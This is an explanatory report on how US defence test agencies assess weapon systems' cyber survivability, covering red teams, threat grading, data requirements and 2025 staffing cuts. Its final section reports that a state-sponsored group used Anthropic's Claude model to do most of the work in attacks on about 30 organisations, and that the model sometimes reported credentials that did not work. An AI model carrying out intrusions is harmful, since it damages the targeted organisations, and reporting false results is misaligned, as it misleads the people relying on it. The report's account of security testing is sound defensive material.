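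In a penetration test, the testers exploit the weakness to find out what it lets them reach. OPTEVFOR's team works through reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and what it calls post-exploitation, which means taking useful information from a captured machine, keeping control of it and using it to reach other networks. Even an unimportant console may hold a password for an important one. OPTEVFOR therefore defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that would let an enemy affect the mission from a specific foothold. Fixing one weakness may be enough to break the chain, although another route may remain.

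The testers also try to crack passwords and check whether users can reach functions they don't need. They inspect cabinets and ports, read procedures and interview the people who run the system. These slower methods can reveal what a scanner cannot detect, such as a technician who uses the maintenance laptop for email.

To review the supply chain, OPTEVFOR tells planners to trace a software update from its source to the weapon and ask whether it comes over the internet, whether encryption or a checksum protects it, and whether anyone connects the updating device to the internet. They also ask where the unit keeps the device and whether someone wipes it before each use. For individual systems, planners separately analyse the programme protection plan, which lists the critical technology and the measures meant to protect it. OPTEVFOR doesn't require this analysis when it tests a whole ship.

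During this assessment, cyber defenders record how they would respond to the testers' activity but don't act on it. If a defender blocked the testers' account early, the testers would learn that the defender was alert but nothing about the machines they hadn't yet reached. The records also help in planning the adversarial assessment, where defenders do respond and testers time them.

Defenders' written answers are weaker evidence than their actions, because the defenders know that an attack is under way and a procedure that takes one line to describe may take hours to carry out. The answers can still expose a serious gap, for example if nobody at the unit is assigned to read the alerts. DOT&E has reported that many critical missions lack capable cyber defenders, a term it applies to trained weapon operators and commanders as well as network staff.

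### The minimum data

Appendix C of the Department's February 2025 guidebook contains the current data requirements for the cooperative assessment. The guidebook incorporates and expands the 2018 procedures. The 2014 memorandum set out its minimum item by item:

| Subject | What testers had to record under the 2014 memorandum |
|---|---|
| Security controls | Whether the system met a baseline of 16 controls, including limited user privileges, audit records, backups, timely patches and replacement of default passwords |
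| Vulnerabilities | A description, a standard severity code, the subsystems affected, and the consequences for protecting the system, detecting and reacting to an attack, and restoring service |
| Attack techniques | The technique and tools, the starting point, success or failure, the time taken and the level of difficulty |
| Passwords | How many the testers tried to crack and how many they cracked; for each success, the privileges gained, the difficulty and why the password was weak |

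The current list probably asks for much the same evidence, but an agency planning a test now has to follow the 2025 version.

The difficulty grades describe how much training and support an attacker needs. An attack is "low" if someone without formal training or material support could carry it out, "medium" if it takes some of both, and "high" if it takes state-of-the-art training and ample support, as a nation state would have.

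In a made-up entry for the drone unit in the cyber table top, a tester with access to the hangar but no account guesses the factory password on a maintenance laptop, gets administrator privileges in ten minutes and copies a file onto the drone. The entry would list the hangar as the starting point, the difficulty as low and the cause as an unchanged default password. The programme would then know what to fix, and the adversarial team would have a route to try during a mission.

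The record should also include failed attempts, because without them a reader can't tell whether the system resisted an attack or nobody tried it. Readers should treat the recorded times more cautiously, because a tester with full documentation and an engineer on hand will often work faster than an enemy would.

### The Navy's calendar

OPTEVFOR's October 2025 handbook shows how one agency organises the work. Four checkpoints divide up the planning. At the opening one, officials settle the schedule and budget and list the missing documents. Planners then hold technical sessions to analyse the architecture and choose attack routes, agree on the objectives and limitations after the site visit, and finally review the finished plan. The main dates for a system under the Director's oversight are:

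| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 180 days before the test | OPTEVFOR has briefed the Director's office on the test concept |
| About 4 months before | The plan is ready for final review |
| 60 days before | The Director's office has the final plan for approval |
| 45 days before | The programme has delivered the money for the test |
| About 30 days before | The test team visits the ship or site |
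| Within 30 days after | The Director's office has the required data |

These dates leave little slack. OPTEVFOR starts its final planning about six months before the test, when the concept brief is also due. An agency still waiting for network diagrams at that point has to brief the Director's office on a test whose scope may change.

The data deadline is just as tight. An OPTEVFOR board checks whether the testers collected all the data the plan required and notes any departures from the plan. It has 30 days after the data is uploaded for a single system and 45 for a whole ship, so the Director's office can receive a ship's data before OPTEVFOR has decided how much of it is usable.

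### Time for repairs

The 2018 guidance called for a gap between the two assessments if possible, long enough for the programme to deal with the weaknesses testers had found but short enough for the findings to remain useful in planning the attack. It did not specify a number of days.

Leaving time to fix flaws before the adversarial assessment makes that assessment more informative. If everyone already knows that a default password opens the mission computer, spending a week at sea with a crew to prove it again makes little sense. Once the programme has changed the password, the attackers have to look for a harder way in, and the result better reflects the system the fleet will get.

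Repairs also make the reconnaissance out of date. New software may close the route the attackers planned to use and open another, so testers have to recheck at least the parts that changed. If the programme repairs nothing, the findings stay current, but the adversarial assessment may only confirm them.

Many faults take longer to fix than any reasonable gap allows. An administrator can change a password in minutes, but a data bus that accepts commands from any device connected to it may need a new design. The Department of War warns that finding vulnerabilities late leads to costly redesign, fielding vulnerable systems, or both. Repeated developmental testing is meant to catch such faults earlier.

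Programmes have a strong reason to fix deficiencies before the adversarial assessment. OPTEVFOR can later verify that a programme has corrected particular deficiencies, but this check can't change a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable". Reversing an unsatisfactory result normally takes another formal phase of operational testing.

### Late money, missing documents and the wrong equipment

OPTEVFOR's attack team is a shared resource, staffed mainly by contractors, and its calendar covers several years. A programme that asks late may find the team busy when its ship is in port. If the money arrives after the 45-day deadline, OPTEVFOR may cancel the test because it can't pay for the contractors' travel. Ships' schedules also sometimes delay the visit planned for a month before the test until only a few days before, and people on site often raise their objections for the first time during this visit.

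Documents also cause delays, because some don't exist until the tester asks for them and others describe an earlier version of the system. The hardest case is technical information that the manufacturer owns and the government didn't buy in the contract. The planner can ask for this information but can't insist on it, even if it covers the component that most needs testing. The test plan may then have to record the gap as a limitation.

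Testing unrepresentative equipment, such as a laboratory copy with its protection features switched off, can produce a thorough report on the wrong system. DOT&E allowed agencies to save time by combining the cooperative assessment with developmental testing, but only in a realistic operational environment and with DOT&E's prior approval.

The outsider position also poses a practical problem, because as of October 2025 OPTEVFOR's team could only work on site. It had not yet built and accredited the infrastructure for remote attacks, so for a remote test it had to borrow another certified team with permission to operate on Navy systems.

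### Weaknesses that scanners miss

Most scanning tools look for known flaws in common software on ordinary computer networks. Weapons also contain radio receivers, engine controls and specialised data buses, such as the MIL-STD-1553 bus that connects equipment inside many aircraft. A standard network scanner may not be able to communicate with these components. OPTEVFOR brings in outside specialists for some of them. Under the 2018 guidance, agencies were to identify early any attack tools that their teams would have to build. Without this preparation, the report may list many missing patches but omit the bus that carries commands to the weapon.

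A scanner also can't tell when a valid message is harmful. A command to change course may have the right format and come from an approved machine, yet be false. To find that weakness, a tester has to understand the mission and try altering or replaying messages. Trained models pose a similar problem, since a model can misread an image even when all the software around it is patched.

Earlier testing doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. A Pentagon speaker told NDIA in 2021 that developmental test contracts had come to focus on getting an authorization to operate, with vulnerability scanning among the main activities. An agency that inherits such results has good coverage of common flaws but may have almost no coverage of unusual ones.

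Testers also have no agreed point at which the search is complete. According to *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, the field lacks a standard way to communicate how much risk remains, and testing often ends because time or another resource runs out. A test may therefore find few vulnerabilities because the system is well built, because the test was short, or because the team lacked the right tools. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gave reason to suspect the last two. According to that report, testing was so limited that the Department probably knew about only a small share of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

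## The adversarial assessment

The adversarial assessment tests whether an enemy could use the weaknesses found in the cooperative assessment to stop a mission. The operational test agency has a team play the enemy and attack a unit while it carries out a realistic mission. DOT&E (2014) described this as a test of whether a unit equipped with the system can support its missions under "validated and representative cyber threat activity". A system with known flaws can do better than a well-patched one if its crew notices the attack and works around it, while the other crew misses the one attack that gets through.

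### The unit and its defenders

The test covers the people who operate and maintain the system, their commander, the connected equipment and the cyber defenders. Some defenders may be network administrators on the ship or base, while others watch from a remote security centre. Operators are defenders too, since a pilot may be the first to notice that the map doesn't match the view from the cockpit. If the agency brings in its best analysts for the week, the test will measure their performance instead of that of the people who would be on duty in a war.

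The Navy's test force, OPTEVFOR, has its planners match every expected cyber threat with a defence. If they can't find a defence for a threat, they must state that the system is limited in its ability to prevent, mitigate and recover from losses. The commander then knows about the gap before the test, and the attackers know which defences to challenge.

Missile defence shows why connected systems need to be tested together. In fiscal 2025, the Missile Defense Agency ran both kinds of cyber assessment on a long-range radar and the command network that serves it, and later on a second type of radar. Yet DOT&E reported that nobody had rigorously tested the missile defence system as a whole against cyber attack in realistic conditions. It called for tests that combine several parts of the system with the people who use them, because narrower tests might miss the full effect on the mission. An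 attack on one radar could be harmless if another covers the same sky, or it could send false tracks to every battery on the network. The agency has struggled to keep such tests at their planned size, partly because it later judged some parts untestable in their current configuration.

### Planning the attack

The programme's test master plan outlines the attack. OPTEVFOR specifies the place, dates, equipment, attackers' starting positions and intended effects, such as degrading the system, denying it to the crew or stealing data. The choice of effect changes what testers can learn. Attackers who want to steal data try to stay hidden, so the crew may finish its mission normally and the test focuses mostly on detection. If the attackers shut the system down, the crew will know that something is wrong, and the test focuses more on recovery.

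The attackers' storyboards draw on the cooperative assessment and set out the steps from a first foothold to the intended effect. Planners must also decide whether the team may forge, alter or replay the system's own messages, and whether it should try to affect connected systems. Without permission to forge messages, a team could take over a computer on a weapon's network without showing whether an enemy could send the weapon a false order.

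In a large test, an opposing force commander plays the enemy's senior officer and directs its aircraft, jammers and other forces. The cyber team plans with this commander because a real enemy would probably time a cyber attack to help its other forces. For example, freezing a radar display for ten minutes might do far more harm during a missile raid than on a quiet day.

A few people on the defending side, called trusted agents, know about the attack in advance and keep the details from the crew and the defenders. They help the test's controllers tell a simulated attack from a real intrusion or an ordinary fault, and they can have the attack stopped if it endangers people or starts to affect real operations.

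The attack is rarely a complete surprise. About a month before a test, OPTEVFOR's team visits the site to brief the operators and others there on what to expect, and to arrange where to plug in its equipment and run its cables. As of October 2025, the team could work only on site, so the crew might also see strangers connecting laptops. People who know that attackers are aboard will probably watch their screens more closely than they would four months into a deployment. The unit is therefore likely to detect the attack faster than it would in a war.

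### During the attack

The crew begins its mission, and the attackers start from their agreed positions. The defenders can now block accounts, disconnect machines and call for help, which they only described on paper during the cooperative assessment. The attackers may have to change their route as the defenders close off parts of the network.

The attackers log what they do and when. Observers sit with the operators and note what the operators see, say and change, while the defenders keep their own records. Analysts later combine these records into one timeline, so the clocks have to agree. They also check whether people recognised the attack. For example, a technician who restarts a frozen console because it often freezes has restored it without detecting the attack.

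If the defenders block the attackers at the first step, the testers learn that this defence worked, but not how the crew would cope with a deeper intrusion. The controllers may then use a white card to give the attackers the access they failed to get, so that the test can continue.

Afterwards, someone has to return the system to a known state, because the attackers may have changed settings or left software behind. OPTEVFOR expects the programme to plan, fund and schedule this work.

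### Timing the attack and the response

The 2014 memorandum covered four abilities: protecting the system's data, detecting unauthorised activity, reacting to a compromise and restoring the system's capabilities. During a live attack, testers can measure how long detection, reaction and restoration take.

Suppose the attackers use the maintenance laptop from the drone example, and the combined records give this made-up timeline:

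| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | An attacker in the hangar logs on to the maintenance laptop |
| 10:30 | The drone takes off carrying the malware |
| 12:00 | The ground station begins to show old video as if it were live |
| 12:50 | An operator realises that the video is false and reports it |
| 13:05 | The defenders disconnect the ground station |
| 15:05 | The crew finishes reloading clean software and live video returns |

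Detection came 3 hours and 50 minutes after the first intrusion and 50 minutes after the false video began. The intruder had the longer period to explore the network, and a commander might have made decisions based on false video during the shorter one. A reported detection time is ambiguous unless the report states which event it is measured from.

The defenders reacted within 15 minutes of the operator's report, and restoration took another two hours. The unit had no live video for 3 hours and 5 minutes in total, two hours of which resulted from its own decision to disconnect the ground station. That decision may still have been right, but the test showed that reloading the software faster would save more surveillance time than raising the alarm sooner.

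Average detection time can be misleading if it leaves out attacks that nobody notices. If defenders notice four out of ten intrusions, after an average of 20 minutes, that average excludes the six worst cases. Testers should count those six as undetected and record how long each had lasted when the test ended.

Appendix D of the Department's February 2025 guidebook contains the current data requirements for adversarial assessments. OPTEVFOR describes the guidebook's appendices as guidance and checklists for agencies planning cyber tests. Because the guidebook expands on the 2018 procedures, Appendix D probably still centres on the attackers' actions, the defenders' response, the time needed to restore the system, and the effect on the mission. The guidebook is advisory, but an agency that wants to collect less data on a system under the Director's oversight still needs approval for its test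 plan.

### Prevent, mitigate, recover and adapt

The guidebook groups what a system should be able to do under four aims. The definitions come from a 2022 guide to writing cyber requirements, which OPTEVFOR uses as the basis for its evaluations:

| Aim | Meaning | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Protect the weapon's functions from attack | The cooperative assessment, and attacks that fail in the adversarial assessment |
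| Mitigate | Detect and respond to attacks that get past the defences | The adversarial assessment |
| Recover | Return to a known good condition, or at least restore enough to complete the mission | The adversarial assessment |
| Adapt | Keep up with changes in threats and vulnerabilities | Software updates and repeated tests over the system's life |

The cooperative assessment can show whether a password is weak or a port is open, but mitigation and recovery depend on what people do during an attack, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce.

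"Adapt" is the newest of the four aims. In its guidance on the 2018 procedures, DOT&E (2018) listed three key attributes of operational resilience for agencies to examine: prevent, mitigate and recover. OPTEVFOR has adopted the fourth aim but doesn't expect it to affect how its teams carry out tests. That makes sense, because a test lasting days or weeks can't show whether a programme will quickly fix a flaw discovered two years later. It also means a Navy system can get a favourable cyber verdict without much evidence that it can adapt.

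Evidence about adaptation has to come from later in a system's life. DOT&E has recommended collecting cyber data on systems already in service to see whether their survivability changes. It has also recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and the software factories that produce updates. An enemy who gets into a software factory could compromise a weapon through the updates meant to repair it.

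Some programmes have their own cyber requirements, called cyber survivability attributes, written so that engineers can test and measure them. OPTEVFOR must include these in its evaluation if they exist, but it can run the test without them. A system might meet all of its attributes and still fail its mission because of an attack that the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

### From test data to a verdict

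OPTEVFOR matches its cyber questions to its effectiveness questions, so when it tests whether a ship can defend itself against aircraft, it also tests whether the ship can still do so under cyber attack. After a board checks the data, the results go to OPTEVFOR's cyber division, to a working group on the test's main operational questions, and to two evaluation boards.

The Director's office receives the data and reaches its own verdict. A single attack can affect several parts of that verdict. In the drone example, the lost surveillance is a problem for effectiveness, the slow reload may be a problem for suitability, and both affect survivability.

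A universal pass mark would make little sense, because an hour without data might not matter to a payroll office but could be fatal for an air defence battery. The Director's office has to judge how much loss is tolerable for each mission, and it may call a system partly survivable if the results are mixed.

OPTEVFOR may decide not to retest a system if neither the system nor the known cyber threats have changed since its last operational test. A finding of "Not Cyber Survivable" then carries forward, so it can stand for a long time.

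### Why the survivability figures are not a cyber trend

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed 12 systems and judged six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the shortfalls. The survivable share was 50%, up from 30% (40 of 132 systems) over the nine preceding years, but this increase doesn't show that weapons are getting harder to hack.

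The fiscal 2025 rate is based on only 12 systems, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 75%, which includes the earlier rate of 30%. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if the underlying rate had stayed the same. This calculation assumes the systems were randomly sampled from a larger group, which they weren't.

The systems that get a verdict also change from year to year, because the office needs enough test data to give one. Aircraft, trucks, radars and personnel software may reach that point in different years. Some systems lack the data because the service fielded them early. If the systems without verdicts were also less secure, leaving them out would make the year's results look better.

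Cyber attack is only one of the threats that a survivability verdict covers. In March 2025, for example, the office published a report on whether the cab of an airdropped Army truck protects its crew from gunfire, roadside bombs and mines. The summary figures combine verdicts on physical and cyber threats, so the share of systems rated survivable could rise because of better armour even if cyber security got worse.

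Differences in the tests could also affect the results. The office judged 16 of the 26 test programmes it reviewed that year adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. In some cases, cyber testers were not allowed to test certain networks and subsystems. The adequacy ratings were similar to those of the previous nine years, so there is no sign that easier tests explain the higher survivability rate. But the ratings cover all operational and live fire testing, so they might not reflect a change in the quality of the cyber tests.

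The figures show that cyber attack remained a common reason for poor survivability in fiscal 2025. To show a trend, the office would need to publish separate cyber verdicts for similar systems attacked by teams of similar skill.

### The MH-139A and other programmes

The MH-139A Grey Wolf is an Air Force helicopter based on a commercial model. It carries security forces to emergencies at nuclear missile bases and escorts convoys. It has been through both kinds of operational cyber test, and its public record shows how much outsiders can learn about these tests.

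The fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *MH-139A* reports that a military cyber test squadron searched the aircraft and its ground equipment for vulnerabilities that year, as part of developmental testing. Operational cyber testing began with tests in July and September 2024, which the Director's staff observed, according to the fiscal 2024 edition. In the main operational test, from January to June 2025, three aircraft flew nuclear security missions from three bases. DOT&E reported two phases of cyber testing, each with cooperative and adversarial tests. The 2024 tests were probably the first phase.

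That first phase took place before the Air Force had delivered operationally representative aircraft or finished training the crews, both of which it had to do before the main test could start. The phase may therefore have shown more about the helicopter's equipment than about how a trained unit would cope with an attack. If the second phase used the representative aircraft and trained crews, its results are better evidence of how the operational unit would cope.

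The Director's office considered the operational test adequate to assess the helicopter's survivability in its nuclear security missions, except for its resistance to an electromagnetic pulse, which the Air Force had not yet tested. It reported publicly that the MH-139A is faster than the helicopter it replaces but its intercom and gun mount need further testing. It planned to put the full assessment, including the cyber results, in a classified report in early 2026. These public accounts do not show whether the attackers got into the aircraft's systems, whether the crews noticed or whether any mission failed.

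The classified report was meant to inform the decision on full-rate production. Montalbano (2025) reported in *MH-139 full-rate production decision now planned for January* that the Air Force had moved that decision from September 2025 to November and then to January 2026. The first delay came from a late start to operational testing, so the public could not tell from the schedule whether the attacks had seriously disrupted the missions.

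The KC-46A tanker has a different timing problem. The Air Force's operational test centre completed two adversarial assessments in December 2024, and the Air Force then published a cyber report, which completed the cyber testing in the approved plan. But DOT&E can't complete its overall assessment until the Air Force has tested upgrades to the refuelling boom and to the cameras and displays that operators use to guide it. If the upgrades bring new software or connections, the cyber results will be at least partly out of date by then, and the Air Force will have to decide whether the changes require another adversarial assessment.

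The Director's office has sometimes made a cyber verdict public. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective*, the office called the Navy's unmanned helicopter "not cyber survivable". Disclosing the verdict lets Congress and the public know that the aircraft has a serious problem without showing an enemy how to exploit it.

Details of the attacks need more protection. OPTEVFOR notes that even a test plan could help an enemy, because it describes how the team will try to degrade or disable the system. OPTEVFOR's planners must ask the official who classifies the system's information how to mark the plan, since the written guides have often been vague about possible vulnerabilities and their effects on missions. Without a published verdict, an outsider can't tell whether a classified report contains bad news or only sensitive details.

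## Threat levels and the red teams that portray them

The result of an adversarial assessment depends partly on how capable the attackers are. A unit that keeps its mission going for a week against two novices has shown much less than one that does so against people with the training and tools of a foreign intelligence service. Testers therefore have to decide before the test how capable an enemy to portray, and record afterwards the level the team achieved, which often differs from the one they chose.

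### Grading the attacker

In its 2014 memorandum, DOT&E told agencies to measure a system's vulnerability "as a function of an adversary's cyber experience level". Testers do this by grading difficulty as low, medium or high, as they also do in the cooperative assessment. The memorandum's checklist for test plans instead uses novice, skilled and expert, without defining them.

These grades describe the attack, and a capable enemy has no reason to use a difficult attack when an easy one works. If state hackers get in with a factory password, the testers record a low-difficulty success. That record shows a beginner could have done the damage, but not whether the system would hold up against an expert once the programme has changed the password.

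Describing the enemy as a whole takes more detail. Wells and Hoover (2016), in *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, written for the Department of Homeland Security, used four levels. Their scale is separate from the Director's grades, but it shows what "advanced" can mean in practice:

| Level | Knowledge of the target | Tools | Way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Public sources and scans from outside | Free or cheap software on home computers | Takes opportunities as they come, without hiding |
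| Limited | What an ordinary user knows | Commercial software; hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars or dozens of hours' work | Makes short-range plans and evades common defences |
| Moderate | What an administrator knows | Custom software and hidden remote access; hundreds of thousands of dollars or hundreds of hours | Plans operations against chosen systems |
| Advanced | What the network's top administrator and an experienced operator know | Custom hardware and malware hidden in firmware; millions of dollars or thousands of hours | Coordinates several operations, monitors them around the clock and can make another country look responsible |

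An advanced attacker on this scale can also exploit flaws in restricted government systems that their makers don't yet know about.

A red team may not fit the same threat level in every column. After a cooperative assessment, for example, it may know as much about a ship's network as the ship's administrator but have only commercial tools. Calling that team either "limited" or "advanced" would be misleading, so a test plan is clearer if it gives separate levels for knowledge, tools and way of working.

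### An advanced threat for every system

The Department's February 2025 guidebook keeps DOT&E's 2018 rule that an advanced threat is appropriate for all systems. An agency that wants to portray a weaker threat, even against a truck or a payroll system, therefore has to justify departing from the guidebook.

Connections between systems are a good reason for the rule, because an enemy can use a minor system to reach an important one. The fiscal 2018 edition of DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* describes an assessment in which one red team broke into the network of a military command. A second team, portraying a common adversary, then used that access to attack a different command through a trust relationship between the two networks.

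But the rule takes up the time of advanced teams, which are scarce, and a weaker team can often show that a system fails. In the same year, DOT&E found that low-capability attacks too often threatened to disrupt missions. A team can therefore start with simple attacks and move to harder ones as the defenders stop them. The testers then learn the lowest level of skill an attacker would need to stop the mission, which helps the programme decide how urgent a repair is.

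### From intelligence to a test scenario

A programme's test master plan has to describe the cyber threat and cite the intelligence behind it. The 2018 guidance named one source for every programme, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Computer Network Operations Capstone Threat Assessment*. Agencies were also to use threat documents that the service had validated for the system. Under DoD Instruction 8585.01 on cyber red teams (2024), the Defense Intelligence Agency studies how foreign attackers operate, profiles the important ones and sends its findings to the Director and the heads of the red teams.

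The operational test plan then specifies which enemy the team will portray, its likely routes of attack, and its intent. Wells and Hoover listed five intents: to block a task, slow or worsen it, alter the information that decision makers see, steal information, or use one system to reach another. In its 2014 checklists, DOT&E also asked whether the intelligence community had validated the threat, so that a test agency could not invent a convenient one.

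An intelligence profile may be too general for a tester to choose specific actions from it. Planners can add detail from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit company MITRE. It sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in or staying hidden, and lists those that investigators have linked to particular hacking groups. A planner can look up a group, discard the techniques that have no counterpart on the weapon, and match the rest to the attack paths in the mission-based risk assessment.

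For the drone unit in the earlier example, suppose the profile describes a state that likes to attack through maintenance equipment and wants to mislead commanders. The scenario might look like this:

| Immediate goal | ATT&CK technique | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | Replication through removable media | Infects the maintenance laptop from a USB stick |
| Gain control | Default accounts | Logs on with the factory password |
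| Harm the mission | Stored data manipulation | Alters the surveillance data on the drone |

The catalogue has two weaknesses for this purpose. It records techniques already seen and reported, mostly on ordinary computer networks, so it has little about military data buses. It also doesn't grade how skilfully a technique is used. A careless attacker and a careful one can both use a "default account", but the difference in skill may determine whether anyone notices.

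According to DOT&E's fiscal 2017 *Cybersecurity* report, defenders detected red teams much more often when the teams had to bring their own unauthorised tools. The teams preferred to use the administrators' tools already on the network, which made their activity harder to tell from normal work. A scenario that copies an enemy's techniques but not its caution will therefore make the defenders look better than they are.

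Intelligence can also show how much the enemy already knows. After many reports in fiscal 2017 of thefts of unclassified data from defence contractors, DOT&E had engineers, operators, intelligence experts and red team members study what an attacker could do with the stolen documents about specific systems, including by combining them. If a state has probably stolen a weapon's network diagrams, giving the same diagrams to the red team makes the test more realistic as well as quicker.

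### The Small Diameter Bomb II

Poor records can make a cyber test lose its value even when the test agency chooses the right enemy to emulate. The Small Diameter Bomb II is a gliding bomb that can receive new target information by radio after release. Its testers documented their cyber test so poorly that the Director's office could not determine how sophisticated an enemy they had emulated.

If a red team's skill is unknown, a successful attack still proves that the weakness exists, although the programme can't tell how many enemies could exploit it. A failed attack proves very little, because the weapon may have resisted a state's best methods, or the team may have tried a few public tools and stopped.

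The 2014 data list would have prevented most of this uncertainty, because it called for a record of every attempt and its difficulty. DOT&E also wanted to know whether the attacking team would deliver its own report and data. With that record, an analyst who wasn't at the test could compare the team's actions with the intelligence profile and judge which parts of the enemy the team had portrayed. Later testers could also repeat the failed attacks after a software update instead of starting again.

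### Certification and authorisation

A cyber red team needs three approvals before it attacks a Department network. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the team after evaluating whether it can imitate an enemy without undue risk to the network. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, then accredits it to work across the boundaries between the Department's networks. Finally, the official responsible for the network or system authorises each event.

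By 2014, the Director required NSA-certified teams for adversarial assessments. In January 2024, Instruction 8585.01 brought together the rules on governing, scheduling and reporting. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) traced the instruction to gaps that the Department's Inspector General found in a March 2020 audit, and to a study of the teams' capabilities, capacity and future demand that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2020 defence authorization act. Congress required a further review in section 1507 of the fiscal 2024 act.

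Certified teams must be able to play three roles unless the Department's chief information officer grants a waiver. As *testers*, they attack systems that the Department is buying, sometimes openly and with the owner's help. As *assessors*, they attack live networks while only a few trusted agents know what they are doing. As *aggressors*, they play the enemy in exercises and imitate a specific foreign actor as closely as they can.

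Only the aggressor role is defined as imitating a specific foreign actor. A team in the tester role uses "threat-based capabilities", a looser standard. In a weapon test, the requirement to portray a particular enemy comes from the operational test procedures and the approved plan. Certification shows that a team is competent and safe, so readers of a report that gives only the team's certification can't tell which enemy the team portrayed.

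DoD also regulates the teams' tools. Cyber Command must run a standard process for developing them, with the Director's technical support, and can ask to see the evidence that a toolkit is safe. In return, an accredited team doesn't need a separate authorization to operate for its tools.

To keep later tests realistic, an organisation that a red team has attacked must unblock the team's internet addresses after the test and destroy its lists of those addresses and of the team's digital signatures. Otherwise, its defenders could do well in the next test by recognising the red team, without getting any better at recognising an enemy.

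### Staff, tools and time

The available teams may not be able to meet the target set by the advanced-threat rule. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that a continuing shortage of certified teams was causing more and more conflicts and delays in operational tests. Cyber protection teams, which defend networks, included some people who could help portray a threat, but they lacked NSA certification and the skills of a full red team.

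Demand for red teams kept growing. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational cyber tests across 38 programmes and carried out more than 50 assessments with commands and services. One Army red team, from the Threat Systems Management Office, took part in more than 200 events that year. It met its threat-portrayal objectives in most of them, but DOT&E saw a growing number in which the team needed more time.

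DOT&E attributed this to improved network defences and to the team having too little time to prepare the full range of attacks that its assigned enemy would use. Either can cause an attack to fail, so a reader needs to know how long the team had to prepare before treating a drop in successful attacks as progress.

Other reviews that year found that the best teams had more work than they could handle. Many of their most expert members left for commercial jobs that paid more or involved less travel. The teams also lacked the time and money to develop new tools. These problems make each other worse, since a team that loses its best programmers and goes from one test to the next has nobody free to build the tools an advanced enemy would have.

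A small Advanced Cyber Operations team partly makes up for this. It supplies other red teams with skills that some of them lack, and leads work on new attack tools. The Department can therefore send its few specialists to the tests that most need them, but they can't be at every test.

Red teams also have limited time on the network. Most tests and training events last one or two weeks, while a real attacker may prepare for much longer. Red teams given more time often found more vulnerabilities and better understood what they meant for the mission, so the Director's office has also supported long-duration campaigns against fielded networks. A programme can shorten the reconnaissance by giving the team documents, but that doesn't give it time to write malware for a specialised component.

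In fiscal 2018, DOT&E reported "a gap between DOD cyber Red Team capabilities and the advanced persistent threat". An advanced persistent threat is a well-resourced attacker, usually a state, that stays in a network for a long time. DOT&E warned that portraying the threat incompletely could give commanders and network owners a false sense of confidence. It also estimated that defences weren't improving faster than the capabilities of potential enemies.

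### The expertise still missing in 2025

The shortage has lasted. In the fiscal 2025 annual report, the chapter titled DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained operational testers and more red teams to meet rising demand for adversarial tests. DOT&E wanted existing teams fully staffed and trained on new enemy techniques. It also listed four areas in which cyber test teams need more expertise:

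- cloud systems
- networks that use unusual protocols
- systems that exchange vital mission data by radio
- attack and defence based on AI and machine learning

Two of these problems are old. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E asked for more tools and expertise for equipment that doesn't use internet protocols, and for attacks through radio, acoustic and radar signals. It was asking for much the same skills eight years later.

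The 2018 requirement to identify missing attack tools early can help fill such gaps one programme at a time, but only if the programme starts soon enough and pays for the tools. Otherwise the test report may describe an advanced threat even though the red team never attacked the weapon's radio link.

Simulators have a similar gap. The Joint Simulation Environment lets the Navy and Air Force rehearse fights that are too complex or secret for an open-air range. DOT&E reported that the simulator needs to represent advanced cyber threats against US forces. Until it does, crews can fly there against an advanced enemy's missiles without facing its cyberattacks.

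### The 2025 cuts to the Director's staff

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

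The order did not close any red teams, which belong to the services and defence agencies. Under DoD's instruction, the Director's office oversees cyber tests of designated programmes, arranges red teams for assessments at the combatant commands, helps decide which requests come first and passes the findings to Cyber Command. But the office now has about half its former staff, so it has fewer people to notice when a team portrays a weaker enemy than the plan called for.

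One documented result is that the office could not observe a cyber assessment of DoD365, the Department's version of Microsoft's cloud software for email, documents and meetings. The assessment still took place, and its findings may be sound. An independent observer can see how hard the attackers tried, whether someone helped the defenders and which attacks the team dropped for lack of time. Without one, the office depends on the records of the people who ran the test, which can contain very little, as they did for the Small Diameter Bomb II.

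It is harder to tell how far the cuts have weakened cyber testing in general. The GAO audit found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee programmes, but one unobserved assessment isn't enough to establish whether tests have become easier to pass. DOT&E said in the annual report that it would study the Department's whole test workforce to understand the effect of recent reductions and find gaps in expertise.

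### AI as an attacker's tool

The scales for grading attackers depend on skill and labour being scarce. Wells and Hoover measured tools partly in hours of work, from dozens for a limited attacker to thousands for an advanced one. In 2014, DOT&E defined a high-difficulty technique by the training and material support it required. An AI model that can write and correct attack software reduces the need for skill and labour.

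At a March 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND warned that future AI with human-level abilities might guide non-experts through making dangerous malware. He also asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand.

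A less extreme version soon appeared. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Models have since become much better at programming and finding flaws in software.

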